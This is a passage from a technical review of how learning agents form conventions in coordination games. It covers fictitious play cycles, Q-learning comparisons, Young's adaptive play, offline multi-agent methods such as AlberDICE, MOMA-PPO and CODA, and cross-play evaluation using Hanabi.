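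The theorem is less helpful when agents need to act differently. In one of the paper's examples, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If each group needs both taxis, the taxis are playing a matching game, which a shared policy solves. If each group needs only one, the team earns 2 when the taxis split up and 1 when they do not. The best shared policy is then a coin toss, which earns 1.5 on average. Retraining one taxi cannot improve on this, because the team still averages 1.5 whatever that taxi does, as long as the other tosses a coin. To do better, an engineer would have to change both taxis' policies at once, in opposite directions.

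Emmons and colleagues checked how common this is by generating 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. In games that gave their highest payoffs for matching, the best shared policy never involved randomising. In games with random payoffs, it involved randomising in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

So policy sharing suits matching games well, though only within one training run.

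### How two learners can miss each other forever

Agents that jump straight to their best reply can do much worse than gradient learners, which move a little at a time. Suppose agent 1 pulls A and agent 2 pulls B, and from then on each makes the best reply to the other's last pull. They pull (B, A) in the next round, then (A, B), and keep alternating without ever matching.

Agents can end this cycle by making independent random choices. If each agent keeps its old lever with probability 1/2 instead of switching to its best reply, the pair has an even chance of matching in each round, as in the repeated game with two options. The probability of ten further misses in a row is therefore 1/1,024. Once the agents match, each agent's best reply is to keep its lever, so they stay matched. If both agents used the same random seed, they would always keep or switch levers together, and the cycle would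 continue.

A longer memory does not necessarily help. In fictitious play, each agent chooses the best reply to the frequencies of its partner's past actions. An agent may start with a weight on each of its partner's possible actions, as if it had already seen some play. Suppose agent 1 starts with weights of 1 for A and √2 for B, and agent 2 with √2 for A and 1 for B.

| Round | Agent 1's weights (A, B) | Agent 2's weights (A, B) | Pulls |
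|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.41 | 1.41, 1 | B, A |
| 2 | 2, 1.41 | 1.41, 2 | A, B |
| 3 | 2, 2.41 | 2.41, 2 | B, A |
| 4 | 3, 2.41 | 2.41, 3 | A, B |

The pattern never ends. Each agent's estimate of its partner's play approaches half A and half B. This is an equilibrium, and learning is usually judged successful if beliefs approach one. But the pair earns 0 in every round, while agents that actually tossed coins would average 1/2.

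*Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Sela and Herreiner, 1997) traces this kind of example to the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps. It proves that agents using fictitious play eventually coordinate in almost every game with two players, two actions and a reward only for coordinating. The matching game belongs to the vanishingly small class of exceptions because its exact symmetry keeps the agents' counts in step.

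With whole-number weights, the agents escape the cycle when their counts tie. If they begin with (1, 2) and (2, 1), both have tied counts after one round, choose at random, and match with probability 1/2. If they miss, the next tie comes two rounds later. But agents that begin with (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25) cycle endlessly, because the gap between each agent's two counts swings between 0.5 and −0.5 and never reaches zero. Sela and Herreiner's remark that an endless cycle needs irrational beliefs or payoffs is therefore not quite right.

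Forgetting the distant past does not solve the problem by itself either. If each agent remembers only an odd number of recent rounds, the levers can never tie, and a pair that failed to coordinate in every remembered round will keep failing.

Stranger cycles appear when the agents' preferences differ slightly. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) describes two groups of academics who want to announce the same version of the same doctrine. There are three doctrines with two versions each, and the groups differ on which version is better. Under fictitious play, they disagree over one doctrine, then over the next. The first three disagreements last 2, 14 and 74 rounds, and each later one lasts about five times as long as the one before, so the long-run frequencies of the groups' choices never settle. A single deviation by one group can put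 both on a path to agreement. In the same paper, players who eventually forget old rounds and also make small random errors do coordinate in the long run.

These cycles can occur, but I don't expect them often in trained programs, because those programs explore at random and start from uneven values. The cycles do matter for designers who remove randomness to make a system predictable.

### More agents and more options

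A different problem in larger groups is that the agents may hardly ever receive a reward. If five agents each choose at random among ten options, they all match with probability (1/10)⁴, or once in 10,000 rounds on average. In all other rounds, every agent receives 0, regardless of which option it chose or how many of the others agreed.

The gradient gives each agent only a weak signal. An agent's gradient for an option is the probability that all four partners choose it, which is 0.0001 at the start. If every partner doubled its probability of choosing one option from 0.1 to 0.2, the gradient for that option would be 16 times larger, but still only 0.0016.

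Groups of three or more can also get stuck in a way that pairs cannot. Suppose five agents choose between two levers, and three always pull A while two always pull B. No agent can produce a full match by switching alone, so none gains by changing, and the group is at a Nash equilibrium with a payoff of 0. When two agents fail to match, at least one of them can always gain by switching.

The first full match is very informative because all five agents receive the reward for the same option in the same round. Agents whose estimates are still at zero can then repeat that option. However, they may stop exploring before the first full match occurs. A designer could avoid the wait by rewarding the group for every matching pair, since a random pair matches one time in ten, but that changes the task.

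### The simulations of Claus and Boutilier

Claus and Boutilier gave their learners a rule that reduces exploration over time. An agent picks action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where Q(a) is its estimate of the action's value and T is a number called the temperature. At a high temperature, the agent chooses almost at random. As the temperature drops, it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

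They expected agents that watch their partners to do better. A joint action learner sees what its partner does, learns a separate value for each combination of actions, and records how often the partner takes each action. In the two-option game, pairs of these learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners. When a joint action learner chooses, it averages its four values into two, weighting them by how often the partner takes each action. The results are roughly the two estimates an independent learner would have had.

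For both kinds of learner, Claus and Boutilier argue, partly informally, that the agents reach an equilibrium if they keep trying every action at random but explore less and less, though the equilibrium need not be a good one. In their penalty game, the agents score 10 if both choose the first option or both choose the third, but they incur a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. The middle option scores 2 if both choose it and never risks a penalty. Against a partner that chooses at random, the first option scores (10 − penalty)/3 on average and the middle option 2/3, so any penalty above 8 makes the middle option look best at the start. With a penalty of 100, the first option has a positive average only if the partner picks it more than ten times as often as the third.

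Claus and Boutilier tried making joint action learners optimistic, so that the penalty would not deter them from the good options. These agents valued each action at the best reward it could bring if the partner cooperated. They did badly in the penalty game with a penalty of 10, because both good options looked equally promising and each agent picked one without regard to the other's choice. Agents reached one of the two good equilibria every time when they also used what they had seen of each other, multiplying the best reward by the estimated chance that the partner would play the matching action.

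### Five causes of failure

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, separated the difficulties more systematically. Their independent learners share a reward and cannot see one another's actions. They name five causes of failure:

- **Pareto-selection:** there are several best equilibria, and mixing parts of them gives a lower return. This is the strategy agreement problem.
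- **Non-stationarity:** the value of an action changes because the other agents are learning too.
- **Stochasticity:** rewards vary by chance, and an agent cannot tell this apart from a change in its partner's behaviour.
- **Alter-exploration:** an agent may adapt to a partner's random experiment as if it were a new habit. If each of ten agents explores 5% of the time, at least one is exploring in 40% of rounds.
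- **Shadowed equilibria:** one agent's mistake at a good equilibrium costs so much that a worse option looks better on average.

They compared five variants of Q-learning, the kind of update Claus and Boutilier used. The plain version ignores the other agents. Distributed Q-learning stores only the best result each action has produced, and changes its choice only when another action looks strictly better. Hysteretic Q-learning raises its estimates quickly after good results and lowers them slowly after bad ones. Recursive FMQ mixes an action's average reward with its best reward, giving the best reward more weight the more often it occurs. WoLF-PHC changes its policy slowly when doing better than usual and quickly when doing worse.

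The comparison used both the penalty game and the climbing game. The climbing game has a single best equilibrium worth 11, a second equilibrium worth 7, a penalty of 30 if the agents aim for different equilibria, and a safe third option. The table gives the share of 500 trials in which the agents ended on the best joint action. A dash marks a combination that Matignon and colleagues did not test.

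| Algorithm | Penalty game, no penalty | Penalty game, penalty of 100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, one noisy reward | Climbing game, all rewards noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 100% | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| WoLF-PHC | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

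With no penalty, agents that learned together still had to agree on one of two good options, and they did so with every algorithm. The algorithms failed only when there were penalties or noise. In the tests with more agents, and in one with several stages, agents that missed the best outcome had always coordinated on a worse equilibrium, so they had not failed to agree.

Distributed Q-learning is the clearest example of how a convention can form. The first time both agents choose the same lever, they both record the same best result for it. A later match on the other lever only equals that result, so neither agent switches, and the first lever they matched on becomes the convention. The rule fails when rewards are noisy, because one lucky reward can make a poor action permanently look like the best one.

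Plain Q-learning succeeded in 97% of trials, whereas Claus and Boutilier's agents almost always ended on the middle option at the same penalty. The results differ because of how fast the agents stopped exploring. Matignon and colleagues started the temperature at 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor each round. With a factor of 0.9, none of 1,000 trials succeeded. The success rate was 62% with 0.99 and 97% with 0.997, but it fell to 73% with 0.998. (At 0.998 the temperature was still about 12 when the trial ended after 3,000 rounds, so the agents were still experimenting.) The researchers tuned the settings behind the table's figures by trial and error for each game, which a designer who does not know the answer in advance cannot do.

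Adding agents exposed the same weakness. In a penalty game with noisy rewards, plain Q-learning succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents but only 6% with four. Recursive FMQ still succeeded in 92% of trials with four agents, but it works only in games with a single state, where the agents' actions don't change the situation they face next.

Proofs that independent learners will coordinate tend to rely on assumptions that exclude the agreement problem. In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura (2007) proved that cooperative Q-learners behave optimally under three conditions. Each agent must learn its own best policy, no good joint action may be overlooked because an agent's part in it has a poor average reward, and only one joint action may be best. The last condition excludes every matching game. Fulda and Ventura add that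 partners that keep adjusting to each other often agree even when this condition is not met.

Neural networks can form conventions this way too. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, trained 24 agents, each with its own network, in a world of coloured berries. Berries ripened faster when more of them had the same colour, and agents could replant them in any of five colours. Each agent earned a reward of 2 for berries of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. The agents settled on shared colours, sometimes switching between them, and some helped to spread a colour they did not prefer. The agents had no model of each other's expectations, so the result supports the view that habit alone can sustain a convention. However, their preferences conflicted, so the game was not one of pure coordination.

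### Choosing an equilibrium by choosing the learning rule

In recent work, researchers choose the learning rule to get a particular equilibrium. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for stochastic games, in which actions affect both the rewards and the next situation. One part of their system estimates the long-run value of every joint action in every situation, and the other treats those values as the payoffs of a one-round game and applies an existing learning rule to them. They prove that in the long run, as random errors become rare, the system selects the same equilibrium in the full game that the rule would select in the one-round version.

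One experiment compared two learning rules on a two-stage stag hunt, with 100 runs of 10,000 updates for each rule. Under log-linear learning, where agents are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it would lose them, play concentrated on hunting hare, the safer equilibrium. Under a rule designed to find the highest total payoff, play concentrated on hunting stag. The game and the value estimates were the same in both cases.

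*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that independent learners that never stop exploring end up at the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes. In the paper's example, they settle on an equilibrium worth 3 although another is worth 4. More data or a larger network would not help, because the learners already estimate correctly what each action earns against a partner that sometimes makes mistakes.

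When conventions are equally good, such rules lead agents to match without favouring either convention. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders at each step and is 1/ε times as likely to choose an action with a payoff of 1 as one with a payoff of 0. With ε at 0.01, a pair in the lever game is matched 99% of the time, split equally between the two levers. The pair switches conventions about once every 200 steps, because after a single mistake it is equally likely to settle on either lever.

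Zhang and colleagues' guarantees require agents to observe one another's actions and store a value for every combination. The researchers prove nothing about how long the process takes.

### Young's model of a population with mistakes

Conventions such as driving on the left belong to populations whose members meet many different partners. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Emergence of Social Conventions*, simulated populations whose members always choose the option that has earned them the most in total. They proved that this rule eventually produces a convention in a class of games that includes simple coordination. (Physicists and linguists have studied a similar process as the naming game, in which pairs try to agree on a word for an object.)

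The economist H. Peyton Young published the most influential model of this kind in 1993. It explains how a population settles on a convention and which conventions it favours over a very long time. Wang and Sandholm (2003) summarise its rules, which they call adaptive play, in *Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time*. The players remember the last m rounds. Before each round, each player draws a separate random sample of k of those rounds, works out how often people in the other role chose each action, and makes the best reply, breaking ties at random.

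Without mistakes, the process must end in a convention if memory is long enough compared with the samples (m at least 4k is sufficient). If player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B for k rounds, player 1 may then happen to sample exactly those rounds and switch to B, while player 2 happens to sample the older rounds that led it to choose B, and stays. If this continues for k rounds, memory contains k matches on B in a row. Both players may then sample only those matches until memory contains nothing but B. Each of these coincidences is unlikely but has a definite chance of happening, so one such sequence eventually occurs. After that, every sample contains only B, and neither player has a reason to switch. Separate samples allow one player to move while the other stays, as inertia does in the best-reply cycle.

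Young then added mistakes. With a small probability ε, a player ignores its sample and chooses at random. No convention is permanent under this rule, since enough mistakes in a short time can move the population to another. If the population is at A and k is 10, the move takes at least five mistakes, because a player must see at least five B's in its sample before B can be a best reply. Moving from B back to A also takes five.

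Equally good conventions are therefore equally likely in the long run. This also follows from symmetry, because swapping the names A and B leaves the process unchanged. A process with mistakes has only one set of long-run frequencies, so A and B must have the same frequency. With n equally good options, each is the convention 1/n of the time.

When payoffs differ, one convention can take more mistakes to leave than another. Suppose matching on A pays 2, matching on B pays 1, and k is 12. Leaving A takes eight mistakes, because B is a best reply only if at least two thirds of the sample chose it. Leaving B takes four. As ε shrinks, the time spent at B relative to A shrinks like ε⁴, so with very rare mistakes the population is almost always at A. Young called a convention stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of the time as mistakes become vanishingly rare. With more than two conventions,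 the stable ones are those that the population can reach from all the others with the fewest mistakes in total, counted over whole routes between conventions.

A convention with a slightly higher payoff may have no long-run advantage when samples are small. If A yields 1 and B yields 0.9, a population with samples of ten needs six mistakes to leave A and five to leave B, so A prevails in the long run. With samples of five, it needs three mistakes to leave either one, so both conventions are stochastically stable.

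The model can favour the worse convention. Suppose that in a stag hunt, two stag hunters earn 4 each, a hare hunter always earns 3, and a lone stag hunter earns 0. With samples of 12, three mistakes are enough to make people give up on stag, but it takes nine to make them give up on hare, so the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare. In *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents*, Myatt and Wallace (2002) identify infrequent mistakes as the crucial ingredient of both this model and a similar one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob.

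Wang and Sandholm turned the model into a practical algorithm for two agents that do not know the payoffs at first. The agents explore until they have identified the conventions, discard any that is worse for both, and use a version of adaptive play to choose among the rest. Once they have followed the same convention for k steps in a row, they keep it forever. The time this takes grows only moderately with the number of options. The algorithm works when both agents run it, so a designer has already chosen the procedure the agents use to settle on a convention.

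### Questions that these models cannot answer

Young's long-run predictions can take a very long time to apply. With samples of ten and equal payoffs, the typical wait before a population changes convention grows like 1/ε⁵, where ε is the mistake rate, so making mistakes ten times rarer lengthens the wait about 100,000 times. Over realistic periods, a population's convention therefore depends mostly on its early history. The model gives the odds of different early histories but doesn't explain why a particular country drives on the left.

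The even odds also come from assuming that swapping A and B changes nothing in the model. A real program may list A first or break ties towards the lower number, so its runs could end at A nearly every time. A symmetric model would not predict this because it leaves out these details.

Simulations can show that a mechanism is able to produce a convention, but not that people or working systems use it. Plain Q-learning failed every trial until the researchers changed one cooling factor, after which it succeeded in almost all of them, so a result for one setting is weak evidence about another. Agents that store what they learn in small tables also lack much of what trained networks and people use in a task, including what they learned elsewhere.

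In nearly all of these models, the agents already share names for the options, or can at least recognize the same option from one round to the next. They also have a live partner to learn from.

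## Experiments with agents that learn from a fixed record of play

In offline learning, agents learn from a fixed record of past play, so they don't get the feedback that lets live learners adapt to each other. Barde and colleagues give pandemic policy as an example, since governments can't start a pandemic for practice but do have records of how past measures worked. They studied the problem in a two-option matching game and then with simulated robots.

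### One game, three records

Barde and colleagues used players with fixed habits to make three records of a matching game with the options left and right.

| Record | Agent 1 went right | Agent 2 went right | Average score in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 75% | 75% | 0.623 |
| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 0.502 |
| Unfavourable | 25% | 75% | 0.375 |

Every record contains all four combinations of moves, so none leaves a payoff unknown.

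Barde and colleagues then applied four methods to each record. Under centralised control, one program chooses both agents' moves. Under centralised training, for which they used an algorithm called MAIQL, the agents share an estimate of the value of joint actions while they learn, but each acts on its own policy afterwards. Under independent imitation, each agent copies the recorded behaviour of the player in its role. In the model-based method, MOMA-PPO, the agents practise together in a simulation learned from the record. The scores below, from Barde's thesis, are averages over ten training runs, with standard errors.

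| Method | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Centralised training | 1 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0 |
| Independent imitation | 1 | 0.55 ± 0.11 | 0 |
| Model-based method | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the tests, each agent always took its most likely action. On the favourable record, both imitators therefore always went right and scored 1, although the original players matched only 62% of the time. On the unfavourable record, the same rule meant that the imitators never matched. They would have matched in 37.5% of rounds if they had chosen actions with the recorded probabilities.

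On the neutral record, an imitator's preference depends on small accidents in the data, so chance would give a score near one half. Centralised training scored higher, at 0.9 ± 0.1, which is what nine successful runs and one failure would produce. Barde and colleagues suspect that small numerical errors in the shared value estimate made one direction look slightly better to both agents. If they are right, those errors served as the agents' convention, and a perfectly accurate estimate would have left them without one.

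### The unfavourable record by hand

In 16 typical rounds of the unfavourable record, the four combinations occur this often:

| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes left** | 3 | 9 |
| **Agent 1 goes right** | 1 | 3 |

Imitation sends agent 1 left and agent 2 right, which is the commonest combination in the record and a miss.

Suppose instead that each agent makes the best reply to what its partner did in the record. Agent 2 went right in 12 of the 16 rounds, so agent 1 expects a payoff of 3/4 from going right and 1/4 from going left, and it learns to go right. Agent 1 went left in 12 rounds, so agent 2 learns to go left. They again go in different directions, now swapped, which is the rarest combination in the record. Either agent would have been correct if the other had kept its old habit. Two agents that learn while playing can make the same swap, but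 they then find out that it failed.

A perfect table of joint values doesn't help. It gives 1 to both matches and 0 to both misses, so agent 1 can learn from it that it should match agent 2, but not where agent 2 will go. Suppose the agents use the table to discard every recorded miss and copy only the matches. That leaves three rounds in which both went left and three in which both went right. Each agent now has an even split to copy, which is no better than the neutral record.

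Many offline methods use a softer version of this filter, giving good rounds more weight than bad ones. If a match counts w times as much as a miss, agent 1's total weight is 3w + 9 for left and 3w + 1 for right, so it chooses left for any finite w. Agent 2's totals are reversed, so it chooses right. MAIQL derives its policies from such a weighting. Barde and colleagues attribute its score of zero to the bias towards recorded behaviour, which designers build into offline methods because value estimates for unrecorded actions are unreliable.

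The MAIQL result is not quite a test of a perfect table, however, because MAIQL's shared estimate is a sum of one term per agent, and no such sum can fit the matching game. Any such sum gives the two matches the same total value as the two misses, but the true totals are 2 and 0. The calculation with w is a better reason to think that an accurate table would also have failed.

### A robot arm with two kinds of expert

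Barde and colleagues next simulated the two-joint robot arm, whose two agents have to agree on which way to bend it towards a target. The researchers first trained teams live, and some learned to bend the arm clockwise and others counter-clockwise, depending on the random seed. The researchers then combined equal numbers of demonstrations from both kinds of team, which produced a record of expert play that followed two different conventions.

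Scores are scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the experts average 1. Each score is the mean of three training runs. Apart from the imitators, the independent learners in the table differ in how they stay close to the record. ITD3+BC rewards imitation, ICQL lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, and IOMAR adds a wider search for good actions to ICQL.

| Method | Both agents see everything | Each sees the target and its own joint | Both see the joints, one sees the target |
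|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised control | 1.07 | – | – |
| Centralised training (MAIQL) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Centralised training (MATD3+BC) | 1.04 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Independent imitation | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Independent, ITD3+BC | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Independent, ICQL | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Independent, IOMAR | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Model-based (MOMA-PPO) | 1.07 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Independent imitation did as well as the experts when both agents saw everything, but its score dropped to 0.76 when each agent saw only its own joint. A likely reason is that the arm's position works as a shared signal. An agent that can see the other joint can tell which way the arm is already bending and copy the experts who bent it that way. The matching game has no such signal.

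These scores depend on more than strategy agreement. An agent that can't see the target has a harder task even if its partner bends the arm the same way. ICQL scored only 0.48 with a full view, where plain imitation scored 1.02, so part of its shortfall must come from the algorithm. Barde and colleagues published examples of independent learners settling on incompatible bends, but we can't tell from the averages how much of each shortfall this caused.

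### The game R = xy

In *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024) worked out how agents that learn from a fixed record of play go wrong. They studied the common rule of responding to a partner's recorded play, which they call "best response under data".

In their simplest game, agent 1 picks a number x, agent 2 picks a number y, and both receive

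R = xy.

Agent 1 chooses a number x and agent 2 chooses a number y. They do well if both numbers are positive or both are negative. The slope of the reward is y for agent 1 and x for agent 2, so agents learning from live play move in the direction (y, x), which changes as they learn. Under the offline rule, each agent instead follows the average of its partner's recorded actions, so the pair moves in the direction (ȳ, x̄), where the bars mark averages over the record. These averages are fixed, so the record determines the direction of learning wherever the agents begin.

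The matching game is the same game written in different variables. If agent 1 goes right with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. The chance of a match is then (1 + xy)/2. In the unfavourable record, x̄ is −0.5 and ȳ is 0.5, which pushes agent 1 to the right and agent 2 to the left, as in the calculation by hand.

Tilbury and colleagues drew a record uniformly from all pairs of numbers between −1 and 1. By chance, the averages were −0.02 for x and 0.04 for y. These small averages sent x up and y down from each of three starting points, towards the region where the reward is negative. A larger record drawn the same way would bring the averages closer to zero, but their signs would still be random and agree only half the time.

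Agents that learn as they play face a milder version of this risk, because many of them store past rounds and learn from them repeatedly. In the same game, Tilbury and colleagues found that these agents took worse routes when their store was larger. They still reached a good outcome eventually, since new rounds kept arriving.

More varied data can even make offline learning worse. The Twin Peaks game has the reward

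R = −A(x² + y²) − Bx²y² + Cxy.

With A = 1, B = 4 and C = 5, it has two equally good optima, at about (0.61, 0.61) and (−0.61, −0.61). Under best response under data, agent 1 ends at

x* = Cȳ / (2A + 2B(ȳ² + σ²)),

where σ² is the variance of agent 2's recorded actions. If those actions average zero, agent 1 ends at zero too, regardless of the size or variety of the record. Now suppose that the record is centred on the positive optimum for both agents. With no spread, both learn 0.61 and earn 0.56. With a standard deviation of 0.5, both learn 0.44 and earn 0.43.

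### Learning in turn

Recording better players does not always solve the problem either. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the XOR game, in which two agents each choose A or B and earn 1 if their choices differ. Renaming one agent's options turns it into a matching game. If the record contains only successful rounds, half of them (A, B) and half (B, A), agents that imitate it independently each choose A half the time, so the pair fails in half of all rounds.

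The problem grows quickly with the number of agents. *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a record in which n agents all choose 1 in half the rounds and all choose 0 in the other half. It proves that if each agent learns to imitate the record separately, the group is equally likely to play any of the 2ⁿ combinations. The agents therefore all match with probability 2^(1−n), even though they matched in every round of the record. Agents taken from n separate training runs would have the same probability of matching if each run were equally likely to settle on 0 or 1.

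One solution is to update the agents one at a time. Matsunaga and colleagues describe a record of the XOR game with one round each of (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A). Each agent's partner chose A two thirds of the time, so B seems to be the best reply. If both agents switch to B at once, they end at (B, B), which fails and never occurs in the record. If agent 1 switches first and agent 2 then replies to agent 1's new policy, agent 2 stays with A and they succeed. AlberDICE trains agents this way, and Matsunaga and colleagues proved that the process converges to a Nash equilibrium.

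Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the order of updating more directly in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization*. They ran each algorithm five times on an XOR game in which (B, B) gives the agents a reward of −2. On the three-round mixture, OMAR, whose agents learn separately, scored −2 in every run. AlberDICE and the researchers' own method, InSPO, scored 1. When the researchers made InSPO update both agents at the same time, it failed too. This is strong evidence that the order of updating matters in this game, because the record and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same.

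OMAR also scored 1 in all five runs on the record that held only successes, which favours neither solution. As with MAIQL on the neutral record, some detail of the program may have broken the tie.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in Bridge, a game in which two agents meet on a bridge that only one can cross at a time, so one has to back up. Their record included both teams in which agent 1 backed up and teams in which agent 2 did. InSPO and AlberDICE scored −1.26 and −1.27, about the same as the recorded teams, while imitation scored −2.21 and two methods with centralised training scored −9.87 and −12.75. But on battles from the video game StarCraft II, InSPO won 55% of the time on average and its closest rival 54%. Liu and colleagues note that these battles have fewer competing solutions, so the agents have less to agree on.

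An uneven record can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In another of the paper's games, agents received a reward of 5, 10 or 20 for matching on one of three options and lost 20 for a mismatch. When the recorded players chose the options equally often, all five learning algorithms settled on the option worth 20, and only plain imitation failed to do so. When the recorded players chose the option worth 5 in 80% of cases, four of the five algorithms settled on that option. InSPO, which gives extra weight to rarely recorded actions, still settled on the option worth 20. The bias in the record led most of the algorithms to a worse option here, but if all matches had the same reward, it would give the agents a convention.

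Qiao and colleagues apply turn-taking to imitation itself. In their method, OMSD, agent 2 learns what the recorded player did given agent 1's current choice. They tested it on R = xy with a million recorded rounds, clustered around (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). Independent learners scored 0 on average with a spread of 1, as they would if about half the runs ended at 1 and half at −1. A version with centralised training did no better. OMSD scored 1 every time, as did a learner that controlled both actions. The order applies only during training, so the agents can act simultaneously afterwards. Shuffling the order made little difference in a test on a simulated hopping robot.

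Taking turns works because each agent responds to what its partner has just learned, so the agents must share their policies during training.

### Restoring interaction with a learned world

MOMA-PPO, the model-based method of Barde and colleagues, recreates live practice in simulation. It first trains a world model, a program that predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation and all the agents' actions. It then starts from a situation in the record, lets the agents act on their current policies, and uses the model to predict the result. After a few steps, the agents learn from this simulated play and the process repeats. If agent 1 shifts towards going left, agent 2's simulated rewards change at once. In the matching game, the model has to learn only four payoffs. A small shared preference for one action can then grow as it does between agents that learn by playing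 live.

The agents may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. To prevent this, Barde and colleagues trained seven versions of the model and kept the best five. The method lowers the reward wherever the five models' predictions differ, and ends a simulated episode early if they differ too much.

Barde and colleagues tested strategy fine-tuning on a four-legged robot with one agent per leg, using four records that ranged from random to expert play. When every agent saw the whole robot, the model-based method scored between 0.52 and 1.49, and centralised control scored between 0.12 and 1.26. When only one agent could see which way the body was heading, teams trained by the other methods ran in circles. The model-based method still did best on every record, but it scored only between 0.18 and 0.54.

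The quality of the model made a large difference. When Barde and colleagues repeated the robot experiment with the true simulator in place of the learned model, the score for agents with a full view and the record of random play rose from 0.52 to 1.17.

Tilbury and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no world model. Their method samples recorded rounds more often when the actions in them resemble the agents' current actions. In R = xy, a pair with two positive numbers would then learn mainly from rounds where both numbers were positive, and the averages would move both agents toward higher reward. The method found an optimum in Twin Peaks where ordinary sampling had failed, and it improved scores on a simulated running robot with two agents. But it can only reuse rounds that are in the record, and they acknowledge that a good measure of resemblance is hard to find for complicated actions.

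CODA, which Hedman and colleagues published in 2026, generates new rounds instead. It uses a diffusion model, a type of program that learns to turn random noise into examples like those it was trained on. The model learns from complete episodes that include every agent's actions, and the current policies then steer what it generates. The probability of generating an episode is proportional to

(its probability in the record) × exp(λ × the sum of log π),

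where π is the probability that the current policies give to each joint action, and λ sets the strength of the steering. At λ = 0 the output simply resembles the record. At higher values it shifts towards what the agents would do now, and it keeps shifting as they learn.

Hedman and colleagues compared CODA with three alternatives on R = xy and Twin Peaks: the record alone, generated data without steering, and generated data skewed towards high rewards. CODA reached an optimum in both games. In Twin Peaks, all three alternatives ended at (0, 0), where the reward is zero. High-reward data appeared to work in R = xy, but only because the numbers could not go beyond 1 or −1. One agent soon hit its limit and stopped moving, and the other then drifted to the matching end, even though the direction of learning never responded to what the agents were doing.

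CODA has so far succeeded only in two games in which two agents act once and already know the reward function. Hedman and colleagues also ran it on the simulated running robot, but they tested only whether steering made the generated episodes more like the current policy, not whether the robot ran better. Steering did increase the resemblance, but the resemblance collapsed when the steering became too strong.

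The evidence for the other remedies is also narrow. Nearly all the direct tests of agreement involve two agents and two good solutions. The model-based method succeeded in all ten runs of the matching game, but that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%. The arm experiment had only three runs per method. The researchers built most of these records to contain rival conventions. A record from a population that already shares a convention, such as the drivers of one country, would look more like the favourable record, and plain imitation might then be enough. These experiments can't show how often real records are that helpful.

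A learned world also restores interaction only among agents that train in it together, so teams that train separately on the neutral record can still settle on different directions.

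## Experiments that pair agents trained in separate runs

Researchers usually measure how well separately trained agents coordinate by running the same training program several times, changing only the random seed, and scoring every pairing of the resulting agents.

### The cross-play matrix

The results go into a table called a cross-play matrix, in which every run has a row and a column. The cell in row j and column k holds the average score when the first player comes from run j and the second from run k. The diagonal therefore holds the self-play scores, and the average of all the other cells is the cross-play score. Four runs of the lever game, two of which settled on left and two on right, would give this matrix:

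| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (right) | Run 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (left)** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (left)** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (right)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Run 4 (right)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 4/12, or 1/3. A wide gap like this one means the agents' success depends on the right partner. A narrow gap indicates good coordination only if both scores are high. Square blocks of high scores, as in this matrix, suggest that the agents have settled on a few incompatible conventions.

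A cross-play matrix built from only a few training runs can be misleading. With four runs, the 12 off-diagonal cells all come from the same four independent runs. If each run is equally likely to go left or right, the true cross-play score is 1/2, but the score measured from four runs can only be 1/3, 1/2 or 1. It is 1 whenever all four runs agree, which happens one time in eight.

### Hanabi and the gap of 2020

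Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 upwards. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Every card played correctly scores a point, so the maximum is 25. Three wrong cards end the game, normally with a score of zero.

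Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meaning. A hint that two cards are red may also mean "play the left one". Players who learn together can settle on any of many such codes, and a stranger who uses a different code will play the wrong card.

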